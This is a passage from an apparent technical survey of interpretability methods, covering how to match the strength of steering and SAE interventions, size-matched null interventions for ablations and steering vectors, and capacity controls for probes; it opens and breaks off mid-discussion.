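The square root is the step length that uses the whole budget, so a direction that changes the output more gets a shorter step. Matching norms gives every direction the same step length regardless of sensitivity, which is why Luo and colleagues match KL instead.

Both rankings in the example are correct, since the first direction has more effect at equal vector length and the second has more effect at equal change in output. Someone choosing a steering vector probably cares more about how much it disturbs the output. But KL on the evaluated input also counts the intended change as disturbance, so producing that change uses up budget. Measuring KL on unrelated prompts, which Luo and colleagues call an off-target budget, mostly avoids this problem.

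The quadratic formula is reliable only for small steps, so in practice researchers search for the strength that gives the desired KL. This search can go wrong because, as Paulo and colleagues found, KL doesn't always rise as the intervention gets stronger. Luo and colleagues also note that matched KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose", so the result at one KL may not hold at another.

### Matching two versions of one SAE intervention

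*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed Guided-AP) examines how much the choice of measure matters on a real model. An SAE's encoder estimates the strengths of its features in one quick step. A slower calculation can keep the same features and refit their strengths so that they rebuild the activation at least as well. The two sets of strengths give two versions of the same intervention, which usually differ in both length and direction.

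The main task is subject-verb agreement. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and a second noun follows the subject as a distraction. The model has to continue with "is" or "are". For a fixed group of features, the researchers subtract the feature strengths in the first sentence from those in the second, turn the difference into a vector at each token, and add these vectors to the first sentence's activations. They don't patch the first and last tokens of the prompt. The patch has changed the answer if the model now gives a higher probability to the second sentence's verb.

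Zhang and colleagues used the encoder's version, at its original strength, as the reference. They rescaled the refitted version to match it in different ways, then compared how far each version moved the logit difference between the two verbs. The gap is the difference between these two effects.

For their main test of this comparison, they fixed a new set of sentences and the analysis plan before measuring anything. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with a group of 12 features. After checks that the model answered correctly and that the SAE rebuilt its activations well enough, 152 of 512 sentence pairs remained. Each pair can be patched in both directions, which makes 304 inputs. The reference changed the answer on 175 of them:

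| Refitted version | Mean gap (logits) | Answers changed | Changes lost | Changes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.213 | 181 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal total norm | 0.181 | 165 | 11 | 1 |
| Equal norm at each token | 0.134 | 167 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal KL | 0.021 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal KL without the two verbs | 0.029 | 173 | 2 | 0 |

KL matching left a much smaller gap than total-norm matching, with a difference of 0.160 (95% interval 0.131 to 0.191). Both methods used one scaling factor per input, so KL matching's advantage didn't come from having more numbers to adjust.

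Matching total norms reduced the mean gap by only 15%, and the two versions still disagreed on 12 inputs, as many as without rescaling. The refitted version mostly changed too many answers before rescaling and too few afterwards. Reporting only the totals (181 before rescaling and 165 after, against 175 for the other version) would hide some of these disagreements, because losses and gains cancel.

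The gaps are small compared with the effects. In five earlier sets of inputs, the reference typically moved the logit difference by 3.3 to 4.6. Small gaps matter when the intervention leaves the two answers nearly tied. In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, "is" started 4.923 logits ahead of "are". The reference put "are" ahead by 0.233, and the KL-matched version put it ahead by 0.211. The norm-matched version's effect was about 5% smaller than the reference's, which left "is" ahead by 0.034.

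KL matching also left smaller gaps than total-norm matching in all five earlier sets, which covered two Gemma models and another SAE for Llama. One set tested gender agreement by having the model choose "himself" or "herself" after a sentence about, for example, a male worker. In that set, KL matching narrowed the gap from 0.075 to 0.041, a smaller improvement than for verbs.

On the 24 of 42 gender inputs where token-by-token norm matching met its tolerance, it gave the smallest mean gap, at 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for total-norm matching. This is probably because the two versions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but spread their length differently over the tokens. Equalizing the length at every token makes the two patches nearly identical, which no single scaling factor can do. However, token-by-token matching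 has more freedom than the other methods because it uses a separate factor for each token. The result also covers only these 24 inputs, too few to estimate a confidence interval.

Patches of equal length can still have different effects on the output when their directions differ. Zhang and colleagues constructed feature strengths whose patches matched the reference's length at every token but pointed as far from its direction as their search could find within limits on reconstruction error. On 504 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, the mean gap was 0.816 logits. KL matching succeeded on 478 of these inputs and reduced their mean gap from 0.752 to 0.028 logits.

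For the other 26 inputs, the search found no scaling factor between 0 and 2 that brought the patch to the reference's KL. Their mean gap before matching was 1.975, far above the average, so leaving them out removes the hardest cases and makes the result look better. Including them at the best factor found raises the mean gap after matching from 0.028 to 0.076.

Matching failed more often elsewhere. On the gender task, only 16 of 40 constructed patches could be matched. Extending the search to a factor of 4 found a match in 139 of 203 failed searches across the different settings, typically with factors between 2.3 and 3. Those patches are more than twice as long as the reference's, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may push activations outside their usual range. Requiring equal KL can therefore mean comparing an intervention that keeps activations within their usual range with one that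 doesn't.

### Agreement with the reference is not correctness

The experiment doesn't test whether KL is the fairest measure of strength, though the table may seem to show that it is. The reference is whatever the SAE's encoder produced. The refitted strengths rebuild the activations at least as well, so they may be the better description. If the encoder's version misrepresents how the model handles agreement, a smaller gap only means that the other version now misrepresents it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the reference is faithful to the model.

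A small gap isn't desirable in every comparison. If a researcher scaled each patch until it moved the logit difference by exactly as much as the reference, the gap would always be zero, and the researcher couldn't use the comparison to tell which patch was better. To rank two steering vectors, a researcher needs a measure of strength that allows their effects to differ.

The study found that when two versions of an intervention give different results, matching KL can show how much of the difference goes away with a change of scale. For the refitted strengths on subject-verb agreement, nearly all of the difference went away.

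### Calibrating on the evaluated input

KL matching has a weakness in this study. The researchers chose each scaling factor using the model's output on an input, then evaluated the model's output on that same input, so some of the agreement could come from the calibration.

With only two possible next tokens, comparing the effects of interventions matched on KL would be entirely circular, because matching KL would also match the effects. In the earlier example, steering reduced Mary's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, for a KL of 0.037. Any other intervention that favours John and has the same KL must also reduce her probability to 0.8, however much it differs from steering.

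Real models have many other tokens, so the question is how much the answers contribute to the KL. It splits exactly into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R$$

Here $p_A$ is the total probability that the unpatched model gives to the two answers. $K_M$ measures the change in this total, $K_A$ the change in how the two answers share it, and $K_R$ the change among all the other tokens. Zhang and colleagues repeated the matching with $K_R$ alone, so that the probabilities of the two answers did not directly affect it.

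On the 304 Llama inputs, the gap rose only from 0.021 to 0.029, still far below the 0.181 for total norm. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on directly matching the answers. But the remaining tokens presumably include "was" and "were", which carry much the same information as "is" and "are". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that excluding two tokens may not remove all answer-related information.

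The gender task gave the opposite result. On 40 inputs, matching without the answers increased the refitted version's gap from 0.089 to 0.139, which is worse than not rescaling. The change among the other tokens moved closer to the reference's, but the change in the balance between "himself" and "herself" moved further from it. Full KL matching had improved agreement on this task, so its success seems to depend on including the answers.

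Interventions with equal KL can still have different effects. Zhang and colleagues weakened the group of agreement features until its KL matched that of one randomly chosen group, about 0.0011 for both. This worked on 25 of 34 inputs. On those inputs, the agreement features moved the logit difference by 0.730 on average, and the random group moved it by 0.098. Neither group changed any answers at this low strength.

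The calibration also gives each input its own scaling factor, which someone using a steering vector usually wouldn't have. To see how much this mattered, the researchers returned to the constructed patches on Gemma-2-9B and used other sentences to choose a single factor, 1.25. With this factor, average KL on 346 test inputs was 0.0969, close to the reference value of 0.0981. But the mean gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, compared with 0.046 when each input had its own factor. The shared factor made the gap larger on 216 of the inputs.

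Finding a separate factor for each input also takes compute. The search can try up to 21 factors per input, or 6,384 for 304 inputs, whereas matching norms needs no trial runs of the model. The compute was modest in this case, as the main Llama test took 35.5 minutes on one GPU, including all the checks on the sentences. Zhang and colleagues still don't treat the two kinds of matching as equal in compute or information, and they present per-input KL matching as a diagnostic.

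The standard reply to the leakage objection is to calibrate on unrelated prompts. Luo and colleagues set aside neutral prompts that don't overlap with the test data. For every vector, including the random control directions, they search for a strength that gives an average KL between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on these prompts. They fix the strength before looking at any test result, so neither the test outputs nor the behaviour scores can influence it.

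This removes the leak, but it equalizes the disturbance only on the neutral prompts. $F$ depends on the prompt, so two vectors with the same KL on those prompts may differ on the test inputs. In the two-dimensional example, matching KL required a step of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. Suppose the sensitivities are reversed on a test prompt, so that the first axis has a sensitivity of 1 and the second has 4. The same steps now give a KL of 0.005 and 0.08, a ratio of 16. Steps of equal length would have given a ratio of 4, so calibrating on the other prompt made the mismatch larger.

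The calibration tolerance matters too. For small steps, effects grow with the square root of KL, so a vector calibrated to a KL of 0.11 has about 11% more effect than it would at 0.09, which could decide a close comparison. Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 1% reduces this advantage to at most about 1%.

Paulo and colleagues tuned one strength per feature to bring the average KL within 10% of a target, measuring it on the same 30 prompts they used for scoring. This leaks less information about the scoring prompts than tuning a different strength for each input, although a separate set of prompts would have been cleaner. When the search missed the target, they reported the average KL it reached.

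Which kind of calibration is better depends on the purpose. Calibrating on the evaluated input is reasonable for testing whether two patches differ by more than a scaling factor, and repeating the calibration without the answer tokens helps to detect circularity. When the goal is to choose a vector to use, its strength should be set on other prompts, because users will send inputs that nobody has calibrated. Per-input calibration would hide the fault in a vector that is too weak on half of these inputs and too strong on the other half.

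### The share of tokens steered

Eshraghi and colleagues asked whether steering needs to act on every token. They tested two ways of steering fewer tokens. The per-token version adds the vector at each token independently with probability $p$. The block version makes one random choice per text, steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens with probability $p$ and otherwise none.

At the same $p$, these methods steer very different shares of the text. With $p = 0.5$, the per-token version steered 49.2% of tokens, the 64-token block 26.1% and the 32-token block 13.4%. These shares are roughly as expected, since the model could generate up to 128 tokens and steering the first 64 in half of the texts steers about a quarter of all tokens.

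These are some of the results for Gemma-2 2B. Toxicity reduction is the fall in a classifier's toxicity probability, and fear gain is the rise in another classifier's probability of fear:

| Method | $p$ | Share steered | Toxicity reduction | Fear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Per token | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 64-token block | 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
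| 32-token block | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 32-token block | 0.9 | 0.274 | 0.230 | 0.070 |

With $p = 0.5$ for all three versions, the per-token version is best on both tasks. When each steers about 27% of tokens, the 32-token block is best at reducing toxicity and the 64-token block is best at inducing fear. The fear results have standard deviations of about 0.02, so their order is uncertain, but the per-token version no longer clearly leads. Eshraghi and colleagues also conclude that no single ordering holds across tasks and shares of tokens steered.

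One reason is that steering some tokens has more effect than steering others. At every $p$ tested, the 32-token and 64-token blocks reduced toxicity by almost the same amount, with differences of at most 0.006, so steering tokens 33 to 64 used budget but had almost no effect on toxicity. For fear at $p = 0.9$, the 64-token block gave a gain of 0.135, nearly twice the 32-token block's 0.070.

Steering can also be distributed differently across texts when the share is the same. A 64-token block with $p = 0.5$ leaves about half of the texts completely unsteered, while a 32-token block with $p = 0.9$ leaves out only about a tenth. This difference matters for preventing toxic replies, even if the average effects are equal.

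The share of tokens steered also doesn't measure how far each one moves. Eshraghi and colleagues chose $\alpha$ while steering every token and kept it fixed for the sparser versions. They also found that the best $\alpha$ tends to rise as the share falls, so the sparser versions might have done better with their own tuning. Steering 32 tokens with a vector of length 2 gives the same total L2 norm across tokens as steering 128 tokens with a vector of length 1. If the tokens are equally sensitive and the steps are small, the total KL is also the same, even though the second method steers four times as many tokens.

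## Random interventions of the same size

Matching the strength of two interventions makes comparing them fairer, but a random change of the same strength might work as well as either. Such a random change, called a null intervention, shows how much of the effect any change of that size in the same place would produce. Suppose ablating an attention head lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points, and a random change of the same length in the same layer lowers it by 1.8. Most of the drop in accuracy then has little to do with what the head computes.

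A null has to keep some properties of the real intervention and randomise others. What it keeps can decide the verdict.

### Scrambled ablations in image models

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested ablation in a family of image classifiers. MambaVision's later stages combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which carry information from one part of the image to the next in a running state. Mean ablation of a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$ adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The nulls add a scrambled version of $\Delta$ instead:

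- **Shuffled:** the entries of $\Delta$ in a random order, which stays the same for every image and token.
- **Sign-flipped:** the entries in their original order, with the signs of about half of them reversed.

For example, if $\Delta$ is (3, −1, 2), a shuffled version is (2, 3, −1) and a sign-flipped version is (3, 1, −2). All three have the same norm. Shuffling can put a large value in an entry that is normally small, which may do unusual damage. Sign-flipping avoids this but leaves about half the entries unchanged, so it is a weaker null.

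The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation. A positive value means the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the null does. In one layer of DeiT-Small, an attention-only model that served as a control, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 9.66 percentage points and the shuffled null lowered it by 5.44, so the content effect was 4.22 points.

On 50,000 images, the content effect averaged over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the smallest version, was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too weak, so Kousar and Zia also tested for equivalence. After a pilot but before the main runs, they decided to treat effects within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to zero, and the whole interval is inside that range. Sign-flipping gave nearly the same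 average, −0.005. The largest drop from ablating a block was 1.13 points, but the shuffled change in the same place caused a drop of 1.29. The block's high ablation score is therefore poor evidence that it computes something important.

The test did find content effects in the two attention-only controls, up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. Those are the largest values for single blocks, so it would be misleading to set them against MambaVision's average. The table gives both figures for each model, with the largest effect taken in either direction:

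| Model | Mean damage per block | Average content effect | Largest content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The controls' averages are small too, because positive and negative effects cancel. The difference between the models is clear only in single blocks.

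Even there, part of the difference arises because ablating one MambaVision block does little damage in any case. Kousar and Zia point out that a block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. They therefore calculated a content share $R$, which compares the content effects $C_b$ with the damage $d_b$ from ablating each block:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_b \max(0,\; C_b^2 - v_b)}{\sum_b d_b^2}$$

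Here $v_b$ removes the part of $C_b^2$ that sampling noise would produce. MambaVision-T and Swin-T are about the same by this measure. The experiment therefore shows that MambaVision is unusually robust to losing any one block, but it doesn't show that the content of its blocks matters less than Swin-T's in proportion to the damage.

DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 depends heavily on its first layer, without which it would be about 0.46. In that layer, ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1, so the content effect was −8.75. The formula squares this effect, so it counts as much as if ablation had done 8.75 points more damage than the null. Kousar and Zia warn that shuffling can be harsh in networks with a few unusually large entries, but they report sign-flipped results only for MambaVision-T, where the two nulls agreed.

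A single random shuffle can also be misleading. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten. The equivalence result applies to clean images, but on images with added noise, ablating MambaVision-T's first Mamba block reduced performance by 4.1 points more than its null did.

Size matching also matters when choosing a replacement value. Resampling, which inserts the block's output for another image, makes a change about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as mean ablation does, because the original and inserted outputs both vary around the mean. If damage grows with the square of the length, as KL does for small steps, resampling would do about twice as much damage from length alone. Li and Janson's figures for GPT-2 small imply that resampling did a little under twice as much damage as mean ablation, so length could explain most of that gap.

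### Removing whole groups of blocks

Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together reduced performance by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Ablating all six Mamba blocks reduced it by 3.90 points, or 3.7 times the sum. The blocks may compensate for one another, as the backup heads do in the Mary-and-John circuit, or six changes of this size may always do disproportionate damage.

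A null for a group has to match more than the size of each change. Two changes of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block's change separately destroys any such alignment, so Kousar and Zia also ran a version that used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage:

| Blocks ablated together | Real ablation | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffle |
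|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

The shared shuffle does more damage than separate shuffles, so alignment matters, but the real ablation does far more damage still. This is good evidence that the groups carry information that single-block ablations miss. But of the four pairs of blocks that interacted most strongly, three did about as much extra damage under an aligned null as under the real ablation. With separate shuffles as the null, the blocks in all four pairs would have appeared to compensate for each other.

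### Random directions for steering

The usual baseline for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length, which can also change behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo up and down on a narrative property labelled SOCIAL. At a strength of 16, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.58 percentage points. Compared with no steering, steering up with the real vector raised the measure by about 17 points and steering down lowered it by about 24, so downward steering looks more effective. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8 points, so upward steering does. The comparison used only one random direction, and another might have shifted the measure differently.

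Random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random one with $d$ entries, each squared entry averages $1/d$ and a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The random vector's cosine similarity with the steering vector is its component along that vector, which has the same spread as a single entry, about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 entries, so the spread is about 0.014.

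A vector that beats random directions has therefore beaten only directions that have almost nothing in common with it. Testing whether it also beats somewhat similar directions is harder and requires a different null.

### SteerCheck's three null families

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They built it from 128 pairs of texts, by averaging the difference in activations within each pair. They then drew 320 directions from each of three families:

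- **Isotropic:** completely random directions.
- **Principal subspace:** random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised:** the same average over the 128 pairs, but with each pair's difference reversed with probability one half.

The strength of every direction was adjusted to produce the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, as described in the previous section. The behaviour score was the difference in logits between two answers, and the steering vector raised it by 4.23 on average.

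| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted $p$ | Spread of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

If $k$ of $N$ draws have an effect at least as large as the real one, the $p$-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$ before adjusting for the three comparisons. The preset threshold was 0.01, so the vector passed against the first two families and failed against the third.

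The third comparison failed narrowly. With no exceedances in the other families, it would have passed if two draws, rather than four, had exceeded 4.23. If the true rate is 4 in 320, a new set of 320 draws would have two or fewer above 4.23 about a quarter of the time.

### Why reversing the pairs leaves similar directions

Randomly reversing the pairs' differences mostly shortens the component they share, rather than removing it. Suppose each difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction and a component of 4 in an unrelated direction of its own. Without reversals, the shared component is still 3 in the average over 128 pairs, while the unrelated ones mostly cancel and leave about $4/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.35.

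If the researcher reverses each pair at random, the shared components also partly cancel, typically leaving $3/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.27. The unrelated part is still about 0.35. The resulting vector has length 0.44, compared with 3.02 for the original, but its cosine with the shared direction typically has magnitude 0.27/0.44, or 0.6. Scaling the vector up to the same KL restores the lost length. Using more pairs doesn't reduce this cosine, because both parts shrink by the same factor.

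Luo and colleagues derive the general version. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example above, $A$ is 3/5. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577.

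The four directions that beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Across the whole sign-randomised family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

The $p$-value is still valid despite this overlap, provided that each pair could equally well have been the other way round if the labels had no real connection to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues accept the failed result. But failing the test doesn't show that the labels are irrelevant. In the example, correct labels made the average about seven times as long, and matching the strength removes that difference. The comparison tests whether this direction beats others built from the same pairs, many of which point nearly the same way.

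When all 960 directions are pooled, those with a cosine near 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect and those near 0.5 had 85%, so the effect does not require a precise direction. Isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's, so a typical random change of this strength would produce about a quarter of the effect. The rest depends on direction, since reversing the steering vector changed the score by −3.90.

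### SteerCheck's positive controls and limits

Besides comparing averages, the full test required the vector to beat all three families on the seventh-lowest of its 128 individual effects, to check that a good average didn't hide harm to some items. The vector's value was −1.50, and it failed against every family. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would meet this requirement, so the failure is weak evidence against the vector.

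They ran positive controls to check that the full test could be passed. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from the assumption that each pair is equally likely to be in either order.

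The controls may also have had an easier comparison than the sycophancy test. Their sign-randomised family reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, whereas the sycophancy test reversed each pair independently. In the example with components of 3 and 4, exact balance would cancel the shared component, and the null directions would be almost unrelated to the target. Real pairs vary, so some alignment would remain, but probably less than in the sycophancy test. Luo and colleagues caution that their analysis of alignment doesn't apply to the balanced version.

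The analysis of cosines was not part of the original plan, and the relationship between cosine and effect comes from one behaviour in one layer of one model. Calculating cosines requires no further model runs. Their spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of layer, behaviour and model, but all the models were from the Qwen family.

Comparing a vector with these nulls cannot establish that it does what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tried their vectors on 64 facts, with a user who was either wrong or right about each. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. In three, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. Those vectors may simply make the model disagree with users.

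### A second study with a different verdict

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about vectors of the same type. He steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. He chose layers and strengths on separate data, which left 109 distinct operating points. On held-out questions with two possible answers, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

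Raj compared each vector with 20 random and 20 label-shuffled directions of equal norm, and with 20 random directions of equal KL. Label shuffling is the same operation as SteerCheck's sign randomisation. All three nulls had average gains below 0.005, and Raj concluded that the effect is specific to the learned direction.

| | SteerCheck, main test | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors tested | one | 109 operating points |
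| Draws per family | 320 | 20 |
| Strength of sign-randomised directions | equal KL | equal norm |
| Steering | towards the behaviour | towards and away from it |
| Main evidence | rank among the null draws | average compared with the nulls' average |

The last row probably explains much of the disagreement. A sign-randomised direction is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, so strong positive and negative effects can average out to zero. A mean near zero therefore doesn't show that each sign-randomised direction has a small effect.

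Raj also reports how often the vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its nulls, a measure closer to SteerCheck's criterion. The vector did so at 105 of the 109 points against random directions of equal norm, 92 against random directions of equal KL, and 79 against label-shuffled directions. For Llama 3.1, it beat the shuffled directions at 17 of 32 points. As in SteerCheck, directions built from the same pairs were the hardest to beat. The cosines between the shuffled directions and the real vectors would show whether alignment was again the reason.

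Steering both ways could also help explain why Raj's random directions had almost no effect on average, while SteerCheck's had a quarter of the real effect. Suppose any disturbance raises a behaviour score by 0.03. That counts as a gain when the aim is to raise the score and an equal loss when the aim is to lower it, so the two cancel out in the average. Reporting the random results separately for raising and lowering the score would reveal this. The two studies also used different models, behaviours and scores, so we can't tell from the papers alone how much each difference matters.

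The number of draws limits what either study could conclude about a single vector. With 20 draws, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so no single operating point could have met SteerCheck's threshold. Raj therefore treats the percentiles as descriptive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random directions to test ablations of a single direction, which allows $p$-values as low as 0.002.

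Estimating the average effect of random directions can take far fewer draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of a random direction of equal norm from each steering effect. Repeating this with five different draws gave standardised effects between 4.84 and 5.06 in its main setting, so the choice of draw hardly mattered there.

### Vectors built for other tasks

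A more demanding null is a vector of the same length built for a different purpose. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, included one in a test of function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They steered Llama to translate English into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. On their scale, 1 is the gain from patching in the activations of a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

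In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.824, while four other directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, but three structured directions scored higher than both, between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of the three came from the same task, so their success isn't surprising, but the third was the function vector for another task.

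Both vectors were far longer than the change the model makes between an uninformative prompt and a correct one, 26 times as long in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, at a setting they chose because steering worked well there, so the contrast between the models may not hold for other tasks. But if they had compared Qwen's vector only with a random direction, it would have looked specific to the past tense.

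## Probes: labels, capacity and access

A probe only reads activations, so comparisons between probes have no intervention strength to match. But a probe's score reflects what it learned from its training labels as well as what the activations contain. Suppose a probe has to label each word's part of speech. Activations usually encode which word the model is processing, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A flexible probe trained on a million labelled words could therefore memorise that "table" is a noun, and score well even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

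A probe has an access budget as well as label and capacity budgets. The access budget is the set of layers and tokens the probe may read. On the 14-token Mary-and-John sentence, a probe that reads the last token in one layer has much less access than a probe that reads every token. More labels, capacity or access can raise a probe's score even if the activations are no more informative.

A probe's capacity matters when researchers use its accuracy as evidence of what a model represents, or to compare one layer with another. A company that just wants to flag dangerous requests doesn't need to limit capacity, as long as the probe works on new conversations.

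### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

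Each word must keep the same random tag wherever it occurs. If every occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and even a probe that memorised words would look selective.

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, with 39,832 training sentences. The weight counts follow from ELMo's 1,024 numbers per word and leave out constant terms:

| Probe | Weights | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
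|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one is far better at memorising random tags. Counting weights would be a poor way to match capacity. The rank-10 and 10-unit probes have the same number of weights, and both reduce the activation to ten numbers. They differ only in that the 10-unit probe sets negative values to zero, yet it scores 16.6 points higher on the control task.

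Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, because memorising random tags takes more examples than learning the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes' capacity, but it didn't reliably increase selectivity.

One objection is that control accuracy also depends on the activations. To memorise a tag for "table", the probe has to identify "table", which is easier in some layers than others. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in its second. The second layer was therefore more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0, although its accuracy on the real task was slightly lower. The difference in selectivity could just mean that words are harder to identify in the second layer.

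*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the worst probe tested by selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe.

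Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a check on probe capacity, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the random-tag version to part-of-speech data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to check for a different shortcut. Its probes take activations from a model's written-out reasoning and predict whether patching them will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone.

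One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. This keeps each position's success rate the same, so a probe that has learned only the position does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

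### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of limiting capacity. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activation $R$ contains about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, and $H_q$ is the probe's average loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

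The argument is correct about information, but it makes probing nearly pointless. Each sentence almost certainly produces different activations, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and we can know this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues reach this conclusion themselves and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

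Their experiments also suggest that part of speech is a poor test of context. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with a control that ignores context. The estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. Both sides agree on a probe design and training procedure. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They repeat this until they reach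 the end of the data, and the total is the online code length:

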